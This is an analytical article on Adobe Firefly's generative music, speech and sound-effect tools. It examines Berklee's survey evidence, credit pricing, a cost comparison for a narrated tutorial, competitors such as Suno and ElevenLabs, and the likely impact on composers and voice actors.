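Adobe presents its audio tools mainly as a replacement for searching for and licensing existing audio. Esther Rehema, a fashion and beauty creator quoted in Adobe's August announcement, says finding the right song used to take "hours and hours" and can now take seconds. Madeline Salazar, the other customer in the announcement, is glad to avoid licensing background music. Neither mentions having hired a composer.

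Other descriptions of the audience are broader. When the music tool entered beta, Alexandru Costin suggested it could be used for film and television, according to The Letter Two. No Film School's *Your Edit Isn't Finished Until It Sounds Right* suggests making intro music for podcasts and soundtracks for wedding highlight reels, and trying out tracks early in an edit to hear how each one changes a scene. The Agile Brand Guide's *Adobe Moves Firefly's AI Audio Out of Beta* discusses company marketing departments, which have had to use stock libraries, clear the rights to individual tracks or pay session performers.

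These users would spend very different amounts without Firefly. A student with a vlog would probably use free music, while a large brand might commission some.

### The Berklee survey

Adobe's main evidence of demand is Berklee's *In Sync* (2026), a survey of 1,003 people in the United States who work with music and video. Berklee College of Music commissioned the survey, and the research company Praxia Insights designed it, collected the answers and analysed them. Adobe supported the work but did not control recruitment, responses or analysis, and Berklee kept editorial responsibility for the report. Praxia did not tell participants who the client was. Berklee and Adobe planned to present the findings together at a conference in June 2026, according to Berklee (2026).

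Music Connection's *Berklee Study Reveals Video Has Become Essential to Music Careers* (2026) describes the method. Praxia advertised the survey in dozens of public LinkedIn and Facebook groups and on two recruiting platforms, Respondent.io and Pollfish. People applied, answered screening questions and received $5 if they qualified and took part. Praxia had set a target for each occupation in advance and came close to all of them:

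| Current role | Target | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Video creator | 50% | 51.9% |
| Musician | 40% | 36.5% |
| Both equally | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Brand or marketing | 5% | 5.5% |
| Music supervision | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The recruitment is a bigger weakness than Adobe's support. People who answer adverts in online groups may be keener on new tools than other creators, and the overall percentages depend on the mix of occupations that Praxia chose. Only about 19 participants were music supervisors, who select music for productions. The screening may partly explain why every respondent uses music in their videos, a finding Adobe highlights.

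### Is it 19% or 32.7%?

Berklee published two figures for the use of AI music, and both seem to be correct. In its press release, it reported that 19% of respondents use generative AI tools "to find or create music for video content". On the survey's page, it reported that 32.7% have published something with AI-generated music as the finished soundtrack. Those shares would be about 191 and 328 people.

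The first figure is a share of all respondents. The second almost certainly is too, because Berklee doesn't limit it to any group, though it does limit another figure in the same list to musicians. The difference probably comes from the questions. The 19% is from a list of places where people get music, and respondents could evidently choose several, since the published shares add up to about 170%. The 32.7% includes anyone who has ever published a video with an AI track. It could also include people who picked up an AI-made track from TikTok and didn't think of that as using an AI tool.

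The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how many people rely on AI generators for music. In *Adobe Firefly's music, voiceover, and sound effects generation tools now generally available*, Mendes (2026) relayed the higher figure from Adobe as the share of respondents "using AI-generated music", a phrase that suggests regular use.

The figures for using AI-generated music in video in any way are much higher, at 55.6% of creators who were just starting out and 91.5% of full-time creators, Music Connection reports. Since only about a third of the whole sample had published an AI track, these figures presumably include drafts and experiments.

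The survey also complicates Adobe's argument about licensing. It found that 86.6% of respondents face barriers to using popular or recognisable music in their videos, but many already find music without AI. The most common sources were sounds saved from social platforms (45.5%), the YouTube Audio Library (41.4%) and the library built into their editing program (34.6%). Generate Music therefore competes largely with music that costs its users nothing extra.

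### Surveys with other sponsors

Uppbeat, which supplies music and other material to video creators, surveyed 1,792 creative professionals in February and March 2026 without Adobe's involvement. Only 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable, but almost 60% were happy to use AI assistance, according to Hypebot's *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (2026). People aged 16 to 24 were the least likely to use AI tools.

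This is consistent with Berklee's 32.7%, because a filmed product review with a generated soundtrack isn't fully AI-generated, and people may use things they don't entirely approve of. Uppbeat also has a commercial interest in the answer, as does MediaTracks, a music library. In MediaTracks' survey, 97% of respondents wanted to know whether a track was made by a person or by AI, and nearly half said they would work only with human-made music.

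Adobe's own survey of 384 video creators found that 71% use AI tools in their work, according to Hello Partner's *More Creators Are Using AI for Video Than You Think*. That figure covers AI tools of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the use of generated sound. The survey is more useful for showing who Adobe wants to reach, because 86% of the creators worked alone.

### Prices and credits

Anyone can try Firefly for free, but Adobe's *Content creation*, its page of plans and prices, promises only "limited" daily generations and gives no number. Paid plans for individuals had these regular prices in late November 2026:

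| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly Standard | $9.99 | 2,000 |
| Firefly Pro | $19.99 | 4,000 |
| Firefly Pro Plus | $49.99 | 10,000 |
| Firefly Premium | $199.99 | 50,000 |

A credit costs about half a cent on the first three plans and 0.4 cents on Premium, so heavier users get almost no discount until the top plan. Unused credits expire at the end of each month. New Pro and Pro Plus subscribers could get 50% or 60% off for six months if they signed up by 6 December.

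All three audio tools use credits even on paid plans, which otherwise include unlimited standard image generation. Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ* gave these rates in April 2026, when the music tool was still called Generate Soundtrack there:

- **Music:** 20 credits per minute.
- **Speech:** 10 credits per 1,000 characters with Adobe's model, or 15 with ElevenLabs.
- **Sound effects:** 10 credits per generation.

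Adobe could have changed the rates since, but the plan allowances it advertised in November are consistent with them. For example, 2,000 credits would buy 100 minutes of music at the April rate, and "100 minutes" is one of the allowances for the 2,000-credit plan.

Some people already have credits through another Adobe subscription. Creative Cloud Pro includes 4,000 a month, so its subscribers may pay nothing extra for a soundtrack. Creative Cloud Standard includes only 25, which don't work with the audio tools, so its subscribers would have to buy a Firefly plan after a few free generations.

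### What a three-minute video costs

Suppose the lamp company makes a three-minute tutorial with music throughout, a narrator and ten sound effects. At 150 words a minute, the script has 450 words, or roughly 2,700 characters with spaces. If Adobe rounds up to the next thousand, the credits come to

music + speech + effects = (3 × 20) + (3 × 10) + (10 × 10) = 190

At half a cent each, the 190 credits would cost 95 cents. An ElevenLabs voice would add 15 credits, or about 8 cents. The company can't buy just 190 credits, so it would pay $9.99 for a month of Firefly Standard, which is enough for ten such videos if every first attempt is good.

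That is optimistic, because if the company generated everything three times, it would use 570 credits per video and could make only three videos a month. The music might also use more credits, because the FAQ isn't clear about whether the rate per minute applies to each of the four variations or to all of them together. If it applies to each, the music alone would take 240 credits. The company can check the number of credits beside the Generate button before generating.

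This comparison assumes illustrative prices of $15 a month for a stock-music subscription and $250 for a narrator to read the script. Narrators' fees in particular vary widely with experience and with where the client uses the recording.

| | One video in a month | Three videos in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly Standard | $9.99 | $9.99 |
| Stock music alone | $15 | $15 |
| Narrator alone | $250 | $750 |
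| Stock music and narrator | $265 | $765 |

On these assumptions, the narrator accounts for 94% of the cost of making one video the conventional way. Firefly therefore saves money mainly by replacing the narrator, and this would be true even if the narrator charged only $50. Replacing the stock subscription saves about $5 a month, and many such subscriptions also include sound effects. A company that now uses the free YouTube Audio Library would save nothing on music.

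The company also has to spend time choosing among the results. Four versions of a three-minute track take 12 minutes to hear in full, and ten effects with four variations each make 40 more clips. Because the sound-effects tool accepts only 30 seconds of video, the company would have to work on the tutorial in pieces or place the effects in a separate editor. At $30 an hour, one hour of an employee's time costs three times as much as the subscription. However, searching a stock library and briefing a narrator also take time.

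### Why Adobe sells a competitor's voices

Adobe sells a subscription to the whole app, so offering ElevenLabs voices beside its own Firefly Speech Model lets it keep customers who might otherwise subscribe to ElevenLabs directly. In August it promised "no separate subscription". RouteNote, a music distributor, thinks Adobe's longer-term goal is a single studio where a creator can generate images and footage, add sound and export the finished video.

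The partnership also fills gaps in Adobe's own range, such as Japanese and British English. The 50% higher credit rate probably reflects what Adobe pays ElevenLabs, although neither company has published the terms. The partnership weakens Adobe's main selling point, because a customer who chooses ElevenLabs for a better voice gives up the promise of commercial safety. Adobe seems to have decided that losing some customers to another app would be worse.

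### What Suno, ElevenLabs and Google offer

Google is the hardest competitor to beat on price. Its YouTube platform offers creators free AI-generated instrumentals, according to *The Great AI Music Sorting Has Begun in 2026* (2026), a blog post from an AI video company. The post argues that this threatens Epidemic Sound and other firms that sell background music to YouTubers. The free music also threatens Generate Music, at least among people who publish only on YouTube.

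ElevenLabs competes with all three of Adobe's tools because it has its own generators for music, speech and sound effects. For the lamp tutorial, its main advantage is the voice, since a direct customer can use Eleven v4 instead of the older model in Generate Speech.

Suno makes complete songs with vocals, which Adobe doesn't attempt. Suno would suit a company that wants a jingle with its name in it, but a narrated tutorial needs instrumental music. A cautious company may also avoid Suno while record labels are suing it.

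Adobe's advantage over all three is that its music, speech and sound-effects tools are in the same app as its video tools, and customers get one bill for everything. This matters most to people who already use Adobe's software.

### Composers, sound designers and voice actors

Most of the available figures measure AI use rather than lost work or income. Luminate's *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (2026) reports that AI-generated songs have flooded streaming services, where they compete with human artists for streams and royalties. It also reports that AI video has not meaningfully displaced movies and shows, though the effect on jobs is a central concern. Neither finding is about background music for online video.

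In Berklee's survey, 26.2% of musicians had used AI for full backing tracks in finished work, and 32.8% had used it to help with mixing or mastering, the final adjustments to a recording. Some would otherwise have paid a session player or an engineer, while others would have done the work themselves. Musicians are therefore customers for these tools as well as people who could lose work to them.

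In late 2023, the consultancy Goldmedia ran a much larger survey for GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM, collecting answers from 15,073 composers, lyricists and music publishing staff. Adobe had not yet shown even a prototype of its music generator, so the survey could not measure the tool's effect on their work.

Without better data, one has to infer the likely effects from what the tools replace. Composers of library music seem the most exposed to Generate Music. They write tracks in advance for many customers, who search by mood, genre and length, almost the same choices that Adobe's tool offers. If a creator generates a track instead of licensing one, the composer loses a fee or a share of a subscription. However, composers already faced much of this competition because so many creators use free music.

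Sound designers' work is less at risk, because Generate Sound Effects leaves the user to decide which sounds a scene needs, place them and balance them with the dialogue. But the tool is bad for people who sell recordings of sounds such as doors and thunder, since ten generated effects cost about 50 cents at Adobe's April rate.

Voice actors face the strongest financial pressure, as the lamp tutorial shows. They will probably lose routine narration for training videos and product demonstrations first, because clients mainly need it to be clear. A character in a drama needs a performance, and TechRadar's reviewer didn't think Generate Speech could match an actor's.

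When Adobe previewed its music prototype in 2024, RedShark News' *Adobe previews new GenAI tools for custom audio* argued that the software went beyond making editors' jobs easier and took composers "out of the equation entirely". In 2025, Engadget's *Adobe's Firefly can now use AI to generate soundtracks, speech and video* quoted Adobe's description of its AI as "a tool for, not a replacement of, human creativity", but also observed that Firefly eliminates the need for people to make voiceovers and music. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a tool that helps a video's creator may replace the composer.

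The American Federation of Musicians and GEMA have both gone to court over money from AI companies. If they win, people would be paid for the use of past recordings, but that wouldn't bring back clients who have stopped commissioning new ones.

Some music professionals expect to adapt to AI. In a 2026 survey covered by the recording magazine Sound On Sound, half of the participants thought original creative direction would most set human producers apart. About two-fifths expected to need skill with AI tools, and a similar share expected to need experience with video and other media.

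### Projects with no budget for hiring

The usual reply to these concerns is that many projects would never have paid anyone. If a student generates a soundtrack for a video that would otherwise have had free music or none, no composer loses a commission. RouteNote licenses music for video, but even its *AI Music and the video creator* accepts that AI saves money for small teams and solo creators who publish a lot.

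This is a good argument for part of the market. Most of the creators in Adobe's survey worked alone, and few people with a small channel could pay $250 for each voiceover. Some of these people will make things with Firefly that they couldn't have made before.

In Berklee's survey, full-time creators were much more likely than beginners to have used AI-generated music in video, so the heaviest users aren't the people with the least money. Full-time creators also publish more, so they have had more chances to try it, and some may have used it only for drafts. Still, many of them earn a living from video and could pay for at least some music. So could the marketing departments that The Agile Brand Guide describes, which already pay for stock music and session performers. When they switch to Firefly, someone probably loses work.
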